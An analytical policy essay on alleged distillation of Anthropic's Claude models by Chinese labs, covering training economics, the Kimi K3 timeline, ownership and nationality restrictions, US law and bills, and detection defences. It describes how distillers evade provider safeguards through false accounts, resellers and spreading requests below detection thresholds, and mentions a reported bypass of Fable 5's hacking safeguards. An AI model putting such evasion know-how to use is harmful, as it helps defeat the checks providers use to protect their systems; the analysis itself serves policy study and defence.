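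Anthropic reported that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers in a way that "made Claude function as a reward model for reinforcement learning", so at least one lab wanted Claude's judgement for RL. But even if all 150,000 of DeepSeek's exchanges had been grades, they would have covered only 0.5% of a run like Inkling's. With 1,024 attempts per update, as in Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2, they would have lasted for about 146 updates. DeepSeek can't have used Claude to supervise a large RL run with so few requests. It could have used the grades to train its own grader, which could then score millions of attempts without sending more requests to Claude. Lambert thinks DeepSeek was probably doing something like this or running a small experiment.

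Anthropic also says labs use Claude to write the "tens of thousands of unique tasks" that RL requires. This is closer to what Thompson wrote, since he describes teachers replacing environments and doesn't mention grading. Using Claude this way also avoids Lambert's objections about cost and speed, because the lab can buy the tasks once, before training starts, and reuse them. With 30,000 tasks, a run of 30 million attempts would try each one 1,000 times. Lambert says finding good prompts, especially ones with carefully designed environments, is now often the hardest part. If Claude is unusually good at inventing them, a few billion tokens could help a lab more than its SFT data does. Anthropic has not said whether the tasks were any good, and a lab would still need reliable tests to score the attempts.

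SFT can also remain important while RL supplies a growing share of the final score. In RL of the kind described earlier, a group of attempts teaches the student something only if some succeed and others fail. With four attempts and a success rate of $p$, the probability of a mixed result is

$$1-(1-p)^4-p^4$$

If the student succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, only 0.4% of its groups are useful. If imitation first raises the success rate to 10%, 34% are useful. RL would then produce most of the improvement, but it would have been far too slow without the imitation. Imitation therefore matters most in fields where Chinese models hardly ever succeed. In programming and mathematics they already succeed often, and Lambert is probably right that Claude's answers add less there each year.

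Lambert and Brand point out that if distillation alone could produce a model like GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, anyone could catch up with those models by distilling them. Inkling learned from Kimi K2.5's examples and roughly matched it, but Thinking Machines also had to pretrain Inkling and do a lot of RL.

### Could Claude Fable 5 have trained Kimi K3?

Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot on 22 July of distilling Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. He did not explain how the government had reached that conclusion, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*. CyberScoop also reports that a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI listed Fable 5 among the models that Moonshot had distilled for Kimi K2 and K3. K2 came out a year before Fable 5, so Moonshot could only have used Fable 5 for K3. Lambert thinks Moonshot had almost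 no time to do so.

The dates below for Fable 5 come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The dates for K3's launch and the release of its weights come from Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, which gives the weights date as Moonshot's plan.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 February | Anthropic accuses Moonshot of 3.4 million exchanges with earlier Claude models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
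| 12 June | Anthropic suspends it for all users after the US government imposes export controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |
| 16 July | Moonshot releases K3 as a service |
| 27 July | Moonshot publishes K3's weights |

Moonshot therefore had about three days in June and fifteen in July to collect Fable's answers before K3's launch. Resellers could not have helped in between, because the suspension applied to their accounts too.

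Three days would have been enough to collect a useful dataset. A million answers of 10,000 tokens each would cost $500,000 at the list price. Fable writes about 40 tokens a second, so each answer would take a little over four minutes, and roughly 1,000 simultaneous requests would produce them all in three days. DeepSeek trained V3 at a rate of about 1,900 GPU-hours per 10 billion tokens, which is the size of this dataset. K3 is larger and would need more, but 1,000 chips could probably train it on the dataset in a few hours.

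After SFT, a lab still has to generate and filter more data, then polish the model with extensive RL. Lambert calls the whole process long and strenuous. To base this work on Fable's answers, Moonshot would have had to start again in mid-June and finish in about five weeks. It would have had only the last two weeks to add answers collected in July.

Moonshot could still have added Fable's answers late in training. Brand said in July that one Chinese lab was updating the preview of its next model every day, and Lambert guessed that the updates came from the end of its RL run. Some labs therefore seem to keep changing a model until shortly before its full release. Moonshot could also have trained a specialist model on Fable's answers in one field while RL continued elsewhere, and combined the two at the end. Fable might have helped to repair some of K3's weaknesses this way, but it is hard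 to see how it could have been the source of most of K3's ability.

In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees about Fable. He thinks distillation from Claude clearly contributed to K3, though it is far from the whole explanation, and that the answers probably came largely from Fable. He notes that Moonshot released an unusually large model soon after Fable came out. K3 also scored almost as well as Claude on a test of whether models flatter their users, which made him wonder about distillation. But K3 could have picked up this behavior from older Claude models. The agencies' list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, available since September 2025, which gave Moonshot plenty of time to learn from it.

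Moonshot also had other ways to make K3 better than K2. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, while K2 had about one trillion, and Moonshot says that changes to the design, data and training methods made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient at turning computing power into capability. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beats Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose, and Fable 5 on 12. If K3 learned mainly from Opus and older models, imitation does not easily explain its many wins over Opus. However, Moonshot ran the tests at maximum effort and may have chosen ones that suited K3.

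The government may well be right that Moonshot collected answers from Fable, but the dates make it unlikely that those answers contributed much to K3. If Claude contributed a lot to K3, most of that probably came from earlier models.

### How far behind are the Chinese models?

Estimates of the gap depend on the model and the test. Mowshowitz reports that, in a preliminary, unofficial calculation, K3 scores between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. That would put it about six months behind Anthropic and OpenAI, but ahead of Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns Grok. He also quotes AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who judged the quality of K3's pretraining separately, and a British government study of hacking ability that predates K3.

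| Estimate from 2026 | Distance behind the leading American models |
|---|---|
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, narrow hacking tasks before K3 | 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 a year earlier |
| Interconnects, after K3 | Perhaps 3 to 5 months, compared with 6 to 9 before |
| Mowshowitz, K3 | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
| Greenblatt, K3's pretraining | About 8 months |

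Earlier figures show no steady trend. SCSP reads the index as showing that the American lead shrank until January 2025 and then grew again. In April 2026 Epoch AI guessed that the gap had not changed much over time, and quoted Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, who thought it might be widening. K3 then made the gap look smaller, as every new Chinese model does, and the gap grows again with the next American release.

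The gap can also shrink in months while it grows in points. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best American score rises by 15 points a year and the Chinese labs are eight months behind, a gap of 10 points. If American progress speeds up to 24 points a year and the lag falls to six months, the gap grows to 12 points. Mowshowitz makes the same point when he writes that "the months are denser now".

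Even if the gap has really narrowed, that would not tell us why. Imagine a lab that did nothing except copy each American model after a fixed delay $\tau$. Its capability $S$ would follow the American capability $A$ according to

$$S(t)=A(t-\tau)$$

and it would stay $\tau$ months behind forever. Steady distillation can therefore keep a lab close without ever narrowing the gap. For distillation to explain a narrowing, the labs must have started doing more of it or become better at it. Anthropic's counts suggest that they have been doing more.

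But other changes at the same time would also narrow the gap, even without distillation from Claude. Lambert believes that Chinese labs gained access to far more restricted chips in the six to nine months before July 2026, whether by smuggling them or using them in other countries. Chinese-made chips were also becoming available, and Brand reports that LongCat, a model from the food-delivery company Meituan, was apparently trained entirely on them. Chinese labs serve fewer customers than OpenAI, which leaves more of their chips for training. In July, a few months after visiting the labs, the two also heard that Chinese companies were starting to buy more training data.

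K3 falls exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models on the index, which is weak evidence against a sudden gain from distilling Fable. A large gain should have put it above the line. But years of distillation from older American models may have made the line itself steeper.

Comparisons between companies are also hard to interpret. Google and Meta have far more money than Moonshot, and Anthropic's terms forbid them to train competing models on Claude's answers. Moonshot allegedly ignored those terms and overtook both. Distillation could be the reason, but Lambert thinks Chinese labs also spend more efficiently, partly because catching up is cheaper than inventing something new.

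### The main reason, or one of several

A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason the gap narrowed, AsiaOne reports. That may be a smaller claim than it sounds. If the gap fell from nine months to six, distillation would only need to account for a little over a month and a half of the change to be the main reason. Lambert's estimate of a few months' gain in a particular field would be enough, at least in that field. The evidence from K3 and from the labs' own RL counts against the much larger claim that distillation is the main reason Chinese models are as good as they are.

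The two people familiar with Chinese developers who disputed the official's view called distillation one factor among several. Nobody can divide the credit neatly among the factors, because the effect of each depends on the others. Suppose that imitation alone would raise a model's score by 2 points, RL alone by 4, and both together by 12. Dropping imitation would lose 8 of the 12 points, and dropping RL would lose 10. Since either loss is more than half of the gain, someone could truthfully call either method the main reason for it.

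It would be more useful to know how much a Chinese lab would lose if it had to use the next best teacher. Training a frontier model twice to find out would be very expensive, as CNAS pointed out, but a smaller experiment would tell us a good deal. A researcher could train copies of one open-weight model on answers to the same prompts, using Claude's answers for one copy, GLM's or DeepSeek's for another, and the model's own for a third. All the copies would then go through the same RL. If the differences disappeared during RL, Lambert would be right that the teacher matters little; if they grew, officials would have better grounds for their concern. The experiment should include versions with full traces, versions with only what an API returns, and one in which the teachers write the RL tasks. Anthropic could legally run it with its own model or permit a government laboratory to do so.

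The Chinese labs could settle more by disclosing what they trained on, especially how many of their SFT examples and RL tasks came from American models and at what stage they used them. They have little reason to admit this. Anthropic could release the lengths of the exchanges it counted, the models that answered them and the dates it cut off each lab. Outsiders could then replace the guesses about tokens and prices with real figures, and see whether labs that lost access fell behind those that kept it. Anthropic could also check its logs for Fable requests from accounts it has tied to Moonshot. If nearly all of those requests came after 1 July, very little of what Moonshot collected from Fable could have gone into K3, which it released two weeks later.

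## Restricting customers by ownership, location and nationality

Anthropic does not sell to Chinese companies, so Moonshot should not have been able to send Claude any requests. American developers try to keep such customers out by checking where they are, and Anthropic also checks who owns them. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to exclude people by nationality as well, and Anthropic responded by switching off its two most advanced models worldwide.

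### Limits by location

China has never been on OpenAI's list of supported countries, but for some time OpenAI did little to stop developers there from using its API. In June 2024 it told them it would start blocking traffic from unsupported places on 9 July. Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu quickly offered free tokens or help switching to their own models, so the block sent business to OpenAI's Chinese competitors. It also had a large gap. Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, said eligible customers in China could keep using them from data centres elsewhere.

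Google also left mainland China and Hong Kong off the list of places where developers could use the Gemini API. A provider can enforce such limits by checking a customer's network address, billing address and phone number. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore can pass these checks with accurate information.

In April 2025, OpenAI added an identity check for organizations that wanted to use its most advanced models through the API. They might have to show a government ID from a country OpenAI serves, and one ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. This makes large networks of false accounts harder to build. Anthropic's February 2026 disclosure involved about 24,000 accounts, and verifying that many organizations with OpenAI within 90 days would take as many IDs. But the check identifies only the person who presented the ID, not the company's owner or the author of a particular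 request. A reseller with one verified account can pass on requests from many customers.

Cloud companies that resell the models rely partly on what customers say about themselves. Amazon, for example, has asked first-time users of Claude to describe their company and what they want the model for. The House Select Committee on the CCP reported in April 2026 that leading American labs had tightened their regional limits and account enforcement, but Chinese companies still got access through resellers and other intermediaries abroad. The committee also described foreign-hosted APIs and cloud platforms as a remaining loophole.

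These gaps matter to every provider, because a lab that loses access to Claude can try GPT or Gemini. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic urged other American developers and the cloud platforms to adopt defences like its own, arguing that distillers would otherwise move to less protected services.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

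On 4 September 2025, Anthropic tried to stop companies in places it does not serve, such as China, from gaining access through subsidiaries elsewhere. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), it banned use of its services by organizations "whose ownership structures subject them to control" from those places, wherever the organizations operate. The ban includes any organization more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there.

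Because the rule says "includes", the 50% figure identifies just one group of customers that it covers. Anthropic could also refuse a company in which a Chinese investor has only 40% of the shares but appoints most of the directors. But the 50% clause counts only shares that belong to companies, so it does not cover a San Francisco start-up that a Chinese citizen owns personally.

The main reason Anthropic gave for its restrictions was that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of what their staff prefer or where they work. An honest customer could later receive such an order, which explains why Anthropic considers who owns a customer as well as how it behaves. The argument is weaker for an API than for a model that customers download, because API customers don't have Claude's weights to hand over. They could still be forced to share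 Claude's answers, their own applications or their accounts.

Anthropic also worried that subsidiaries would use Claude to build products for the Chinese military and intelligence services. It mentioned distillation only briefly, saying that these companies "could also potentially" use it to improve their own models and compete with American ones. It made detailed accusations of distillation more than five months later.

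OpenAI had blocked China the year before Anthropic's rule, which Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) overlooks in calling the rule the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China. Anthropic may well have been the first major developer to exclude customers by ownership, however. Semafor also reports that an Anthropic executive, speaking to the *Financial Times*, estimated the rule would cost the company "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue.

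Anthropic had announced that week that its revenue was running at more than $5 billion a year. If "low hundreds of millions" means $100 million to $300 million a year, the rule cost it roughly 2% to 6% of its sales, which was a real sacrifice for a company still raising money, but one it could afford.

### How to count indirect ownership

Anthropic's announcement does not explain how to calculate indirect ownership, and the method can decide whether a company may use Claude. Suppose that a holding company owns 60% of a firm in Singapore, and a Chinese company owns 80% of the holding company. Multiplying the shares gives the Chinese company's economic interest in the firm:

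$$0.80 \times 0.60 = 0.48$$

At 48%, the firm is below the limit. But the Chinese company can appoint the holding company's directors, who decide how to vote its entire 60% stake. Tracing control through each link therefore gives the Chinese company a majority.

The US Treasury uses the link-by-link method for sanctions. Under guidance from 2014, it treats a company as sanctioned if sanctioned owners together hold 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly. When an intermediate company meets that test, Treasury counts its entire stake in the next company. The table applies both methods to invented cases. The Treasury column assumes that the Chinese owners are under sanctions, though most Chinese companies are not.

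| Who owns the firm | Shares multiplied | Control followed link by link | Treasury's test: 50% or more | Anthropic's clause: more than 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company owns 80% of a holding company, which owns 60% of the firm | 48% | 60% | Caught | Caught only if counted link by link |
| A Chinese company owns 51% of company A, which owns 51% of company B, which owns 51% of the firm | 13% | 51% | Caught | Caught only if counted link by link |
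| A Chinese company owns 40% of a holding company, which owns all of the firm | 40% | 0% | Not caught | Not caught |
| A Chinese company owns exactly half of the firm | 50% | 50% | Caught | Not caught |
| Two Chinese companies each own 30% of the firm | 60% | 60% | Caught | Probably caught |

Following control fits Anthropic's purpose better, because Anthropic is concerned with who can give the customer orders, and a parent company can do that through a chain of majority stakes even when its share of the profits is small. On this reading, the Singapore firm in the example can't use Claude. The broader wording about control could also cover the joint venture that is exactly half Chinese-owned, and the firm whose holding company has a dominant Chinese shareholder with 40%. Treasury's 50% test, which is based only on ownership, would not cover that firm.

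All of these methods require knowing who owns the customer. An email address and a payment card do not show this, and many countries keep some ownership records private. Anthropic can investigate a large customer before signing a contract, but it can hardly do so for every small company that opens an account online.

### Has the ownership rule worked?

The largest campaign Anthropic has reported began in April 2026, seven months after the rule. Operators that Anthropic ties to Alibaba started sending millions of requests through false accounts and resellers. The rule did not stop a determined lab, but Anthropic's figures cannot show how much distillation there would have been without it.

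Before the September 2025 rule, a Chinese lab's foreign subsidiary could open an account in its own name. If it used the account for distillation, Anthropic might never have noticed, and the exchanges would not have appeared in any count of fraudulent traffic. After the rule closed such accounts, a lab that still wanted Claude's answers had to conceal its identity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese labs used to collect 60 million exchanges a year through subsidiaries and 40 million through false accounts, and that after the rule they collect none through subsidiaries and 70 million through false accounts. Fraudulent traffic has risen by 75%, but the total has fallen from 100 million to 70 million. If the false accounts had instead grown to 100 million exchanges, the total would not have changed. Anthropic would have reported a sharp rise in fraudulent traffic in either case.

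During those seven months, Claude's answers also became more useful for training other models to program, which gave labs more reason to want them, and Anthropic probably got better at recognizing the labs' traffic. Comparing counts from before and after the rule would mix these effects with the effect of the rule.

Resellers' prices are better evidence. If the rule made Claude hard to get, unauthorized access should cost more than official access. The House committee found Claude on sale to Chinese consumers for a fraction of Anthropic's price, and some of the most popular offers had tens of thousands of purchases. Some of these sellers may have been sharing subscriptions or delivering something worse than they promised, and consumer prices may not reflect what a lab would pay for millions of reliable answers. Even so, the low prices suggest that the rule and the older limits on location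 added little to the cost of getting Claude in China.

These purchases also suggest that Anthropic's limits can help distillers. Many people and companies in China want Claude for ordinary work, and the limits leave them with resellers as their only source. Distillers can hide their requests among those of these customers. Anthropic found a reseller that mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Resellers can also keep the answers Claude gives their customers, and could sell them as training data.

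The best evidence that any restriction has hurt the Chinese labs comes from November 2026, when people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's and Anthropic's efforts to prevent distillation had slowed the labs, as The Business Times reports. The ownership rule is an unlikely cause, because it was fourteen months old by then and Z.AI had released several models in the meantime. Anthropic had also announced new technical defences only the month before, and OpenAI was not known to have an ownership rule.

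But the rule lets Anthropic close the account of a subsidiary in Singapore by establishing who owns it, a benefit that traffic figures do not measure. Otherwise Anthropic would have to show that the subsidiary was distilling before it could close the account for that reason, and working out why somebody sent a particular set of prompts is often harder than identifying an owner. A company that wants to get around the rule also has to lie, and the lie strengthens any later legal case against it.

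### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos was Anthropic's most capable model, and Fable was a version of it with safeguards that blocked its strongest hacking abilities. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

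The department's concern was hacking rather than distillation. Officials told Anthropic they had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and that people could get similar results from other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government had not restricted.

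Anthropic said it could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Older Claude models stayed available. A provider that screens by ownership has to answer one question about each company, and the answer seldom changes. Screening by nationality means checking every person who uses the account. If one in ten of a company's employees is foreign and 20 people in a randomly chosen team share an account, the chance that at least one of them is foreign is

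$$1-0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

The company could give each employee a separate login and check their documents, but that takes time. If it has built Claude into its own product, it would also have to check its customers.

The government began to ease the directive after two weeks. On 26 June it exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos, but not for Fable. Mayer Brown notes that on the same day another developer released new models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Commerce withdrew the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026), and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day.

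Americans lost access along with everyone else. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes a letter from technology leaders who complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" and that no real risk justified it. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organizations earlier that month, and security teams wanted to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

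Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, pointed out on X that the administration wanted to sell advanced chips to China while keeping America's best models from Britain. The AI critic Gary Marcus thought the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American labs to go home. If Marcus is right, a nationality rule could cause a worse leak than the one through the API, because experienced researchers would take with them the knowledge of how to build a model, while a distiller gets only the model's answers.

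These restrictions would have been a poor way to stop distillation. The order blocked a hospital in Canada as well as a lab in Beijing, but a Chinese lab with access to an American's account would have passed a nationality check.

### What existing law reaches

Anthropic's most obvious legal claim is for breach of contract, because customers agree to its terms when they open an account. It can close the account and sue. But a lab that buys access from a reseller may have no contract with Anthropic, and an American judgment is hard to enforce against a company with no assets outside China. Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York, would be an easier target than a small start-up. Anthropic would still have to estimate its losses, which is difficult when nobody knows how much its model's answers improved the lab's model.

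Trade-secret law offers stronger remedies. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and it treats misrepresentation, such as opening a false account, as an improper way to acquire that information. Identifying the secret is harder, because Anthropic sells Claude's answers to anyone it accepts as a customer. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a program to copy a large part of a database of insurance prices could be misappropriation, even though anyone could look up the prices one at a time. A provider could argue by analogy that millions of answers together reveal something that no single answer does. It would have a better case for reasoning traces that it hides.

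The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who access computers without authorization. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read part of the law narrowly, so that someone who is allowed to use a system does not commit a crime merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. Training a model on answers from an honest account is therefore unlikely to violate the Act. The case is stronger against a company that keeps using a service after the provider has expressly banned it. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court found a violation where a company continued to access Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and had blocked its IP address.

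In its April 2026 memorandum, the White House considered both statutes inadequate for large-scale extraction, according to *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026). The House committee wants the Justice Department to consider prosecutions under computer-fraud law and the Economic Espionage Act, but concedes that some of the conduct it calls stealing exploits "newer seams that existing law does not always reach cleanly".

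Export controls have a similar gap. In published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if the provider does not transfer the software's code or technology. The June directive treated remote use as an export even without such a transfer. Mayer Brown calls that position novel and notes that Congress was still considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. This suggests that the department does not already have that power. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive partly on this ground, but the directive was withdrawn 18 days after the letter, which left the question open.

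The gap also weakens the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods, software and technology. If API access is not an export, a listed company does not need a licence to use Claude. Z.AI has been on the list since January 2025, and US agencies accuse it of distilling GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. If the agencies are right, the listing did not keep Z.AI from using American models.

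Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" for distillation that amounts to theft, Axios reports. By mid-October the government had not listed any Chinese developer for that reason, according to Zhou. In November the Commerce Department listed a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, but *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) attributes the listing to suspected diversion of chips to China.

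Full blocking sanctions would go further than a listing. They freeze a company's property in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with it, so a provider that knowingly sold it API access would break the law as well as its own policy. They would also hurt American companies that use Chinese models. Under Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, large companies that sell access to models need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and sanctions on Moonshot would prevent American companies from making one.

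### The bills in Congress

Two bills would add distillation to the law on export restrictions and sanctions. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it without opposition a week later. In June Huizenga offered a version of it as an amendment to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). Senators Bill Hagerty, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, or BLADE Act, on 5 August.

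Both bills would give the Commerce Department up to 180 days to identify who has carried out "model extraction attacks" and who supplies the false accounts. The department would then publish a list of attackers. The bills differ mainly in what happens after the list is published.

| | H.R. 8283, in the June version | S. 5252, the BLADE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | A committee of agencies votes on each case | The Commerce Department must add the company |
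| Blocking sanctions | The President may impose them | The President must impose them |
| Way out | The agencies or the President can decline to act | The President can waive either penalty by certifying that this is in the national interest |
| Related companies | Affiliates, with ownership of 50% or more | Subsidiaries, with ownership of 50% or more |
| Latest recorded step for the bill itself | House committee approval in April | Referral to the Senate Banking Committee on 5 August |

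In the June version of the House bill, the vote on the Entity List covers only companies identified after the department finishes its first assessment. DeepSeek or Alibaba would not be subject to that vote if the department identified them only in the first assessment, though the President could still impose sanctions on them. The Senate bill covers both the first assessment and later ones.

Neither bill is law. On 15 November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the House bill. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to start again.

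Supporters such as FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, say the House bill would close a loophole through which China gets around chip controls. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to fix the AI model theft bill* (2026) supports legislation but objects to the definition of an attack. Under both bills, extraction counts as an attack if it gets around access controls, uses false credentials or violates terms that forbid training another model. The think tank wants Congress to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, because companies write their own terms of service and can change them at any time.

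The bills apply to any foreign person who carries out an attack, including one from an allied country. Suppose a Canadian start-up opens an account in its own name, pays the full price and trains a competing model on Claude's answers. It has broken Anthropic's terms but deceived nobody. If the Commerce Department identified it under the BLADE Act, the start-up would go on the Entity List and face blocking sanctions unless the President intervened. An American start-up that did the same would face at most a lawsuit, because the bills do not apply to Americans.

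The evidence is another weakness. The Center for Data Innovation expects the public list to rely on disclosures from AI companies, which compete with the accused. The bills let officials infer a customer's purpose from the volume of its requests, its use of several accounts and the timing of another model's development. Timing is not good evidence of purpose, though coordinated accounts are decent evidence. 何 reports a proposed amendment that would require a published summary of the evidence in each case, which would help companies that did nothing wrong clear their names.

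Other proposals are milder or aim at different customers. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an October bill that would have NIST, the government's standards institute, advise companies on defending themselves. The Senate's draft defence bill would restrict the Pentagon as a customer of Chinese models and, according to Zhou, of models substantially derived from them through fine-tuning or distillation. Cursor's Composer 2, which started from Kimi's weights, would probably fall under that ban, and Thinking Machines' Inkling might.

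### Lost sales, allied trust and the leak

Companies that obey an ownership rule are probably the ones least likely to distill. A bank with a Chinese parent will stop using Claude when its lawyers read the new terms, but a lab that badly wants Claude's answers will look for a reseller. The business Anthropic gave up was therefore probably mostly ordinary. At list prices, the 151 million exchanges it attributes to Alibaba over three months of 2026 would cost between $20 million and $79 million. Anthropic expected to lose more revenue than that to the rule in 2025, when the campaigns it has described were much smaller.

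The benefit is also much less than proportional to the number of requests blocked. Labs can collect far more answers than they need, so a lab that lost half its supply would presumably drop the least useful requests first and might lose very little capability. If distillation were worth four months of progress to a Chinese lab, a rule that stopped a quarter of the exchanges would set the lab back less than a month. Labs can also get around this barrier fairly cheaply.

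Anthropic's ownership rule still seems reasonable. It costs a few percent of revenue, makes it easier to close suspicious accounts and is predictable for most foreign customers, since a company in Singapore or Paris can usually tell in advance whether it qualifies. The June directive had none of these advantages. It kept Fable from every customer for nearly three weeks and Mythos for two, and it showed foreign customers that the US government could take those models away on a Friday afternoon. A company worried about this can use open-weight models instead, which nobody can switch off once it has downloaded them. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so restrictions that affect allies can win users for the Chinese labs they are supposed to hold back.

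Broader identity checks might catch more distillers than ownership rules do, but they would have to cover small customers. The accounts in Anthropic's June letter about Alibaba averaged about 26 requests a day. If the traffic was evenly spread, a check that applied only to accounts with more than 500 requests a day would have missed nearly all of them. It would have caught typical accounts at the campaign's later peak, when they averaged around 850, but the operators could then have spread the requests over more accounts. Asking everyone for documents would stop operators from avoiding the check this way, but it would also cause delays and loss of privacy for millions of people who have nothing to do with distillation.

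Screening by ownership is more promising where customers are few and large, because a company that rents thousands of chips for months is much harder to disguise than one that sends a few dozen requests a day from each of 25,000 accounts. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences and aims to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. According to The Business Times, people familiar with the matter say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that computing power entirely. Nobody has attributed a delay of that size to Anthropic's ownership rule.

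## Detecting distillation and changing what the model returns

A lab that gets past a provider's checks on ownership and identity is one of millions of customers and receives the same text as the rest. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) gives the example of a request for a mathematical proof, which a mathematician may want for research and a rival developer may want as training data. If the provider leaves out some of the steps, the proof is less useful to both.

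The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large American AI companies, lists five ways to distill a model, such as asking it for step-by-step reasoning or having it grade answers. All five also have harmless uses. For example, a schoolteacher might ask for worked steps, and a company testing its customer-service chatbot might have Claude grade thousands of replies.

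### Hiding the reasoning

The simplest defence is to give every customer less information. Google showed Gemini's full reasoning traces until 2025, when it began hiding them. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, thinks fear of distillation was the likely reason. OpenAI shows only summaries of its o-series models' reasoning, and Anthropic has done the same since Claude 4, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026). Many providers have also stopped returning token probabilities.

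Summaries can also shorten the wait for an answer, and they reduce the risk that a model's reasoning will reveal a password it has memorized. The provider doesn't have to work out who is distilling to use them. Customers who only want a working program lose little, but users who want to check the reasoning or find out where it went wrong have less information. Academics lose material too, since some prominent early research on reasoning models used Gemini's traces.

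The experiment by Griot, Scotti and Abraham suggested that hiding traces makes imitation less effective. But Javaheri and colleagues found that protection measured right after distillation can vanish once the student is trained with RL. They tested only mathematics, and the students they trained with RL had at most 3 billion weights, so the result may not hold for large programming models. Still, Chinese labs use RL after imitation, so experiments that stop before RL are a poor guide to how well a defence would work against them.

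A provider can also withhold answers entirely in one field. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards had blocked a rival developer's attempt to improve its own model's hacking skills. Withholding these answers also affects security professionals who have good reasons to ask. Anthropic could hardly do the same for programming, because it is a large part of what its customers pay for.

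### Finding the accounts

Providers can tell little about a sender's purpose from one request, but may learn more from thousands. Anthropic has built classifiers that look for distillation patterns, including prompts designed to draw out Claude's reasoning, and separate tools for finding accounts that act together. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to compare each account's usage with its subscription and to watch for new accounts that immediately run at their maximum usage.

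Anthropic has not said how often its detectors are wrong. Even a good detector raises many false alarms when distillers are rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 are fraudulent, about as many as in Anthropic's June letter about Alibaba. A detector that catches 95% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones produces

$$0.95\times 25{,}000 = 23{,}750 \text{ true alarms}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.01\times 9{,}975{,}000 = 99{,}750 \text{ false alarms}$$

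Only about 19% of the flagged accounts are fraudulent. The result depends heavily on how often the detector flags honest customers.

| Honest accounts wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of flagged accounts that are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,750 | 19% |
| 0.1% | 9,975 | 70% |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 96% |

In the 1% case, nearly 100,000 honest customers would lose service if the provider automatically closed every flagged account. Employees could check each account first. At ten minutes each, 123,500 accounts would take about 20,600 hours, or roughly ten people working for a year.

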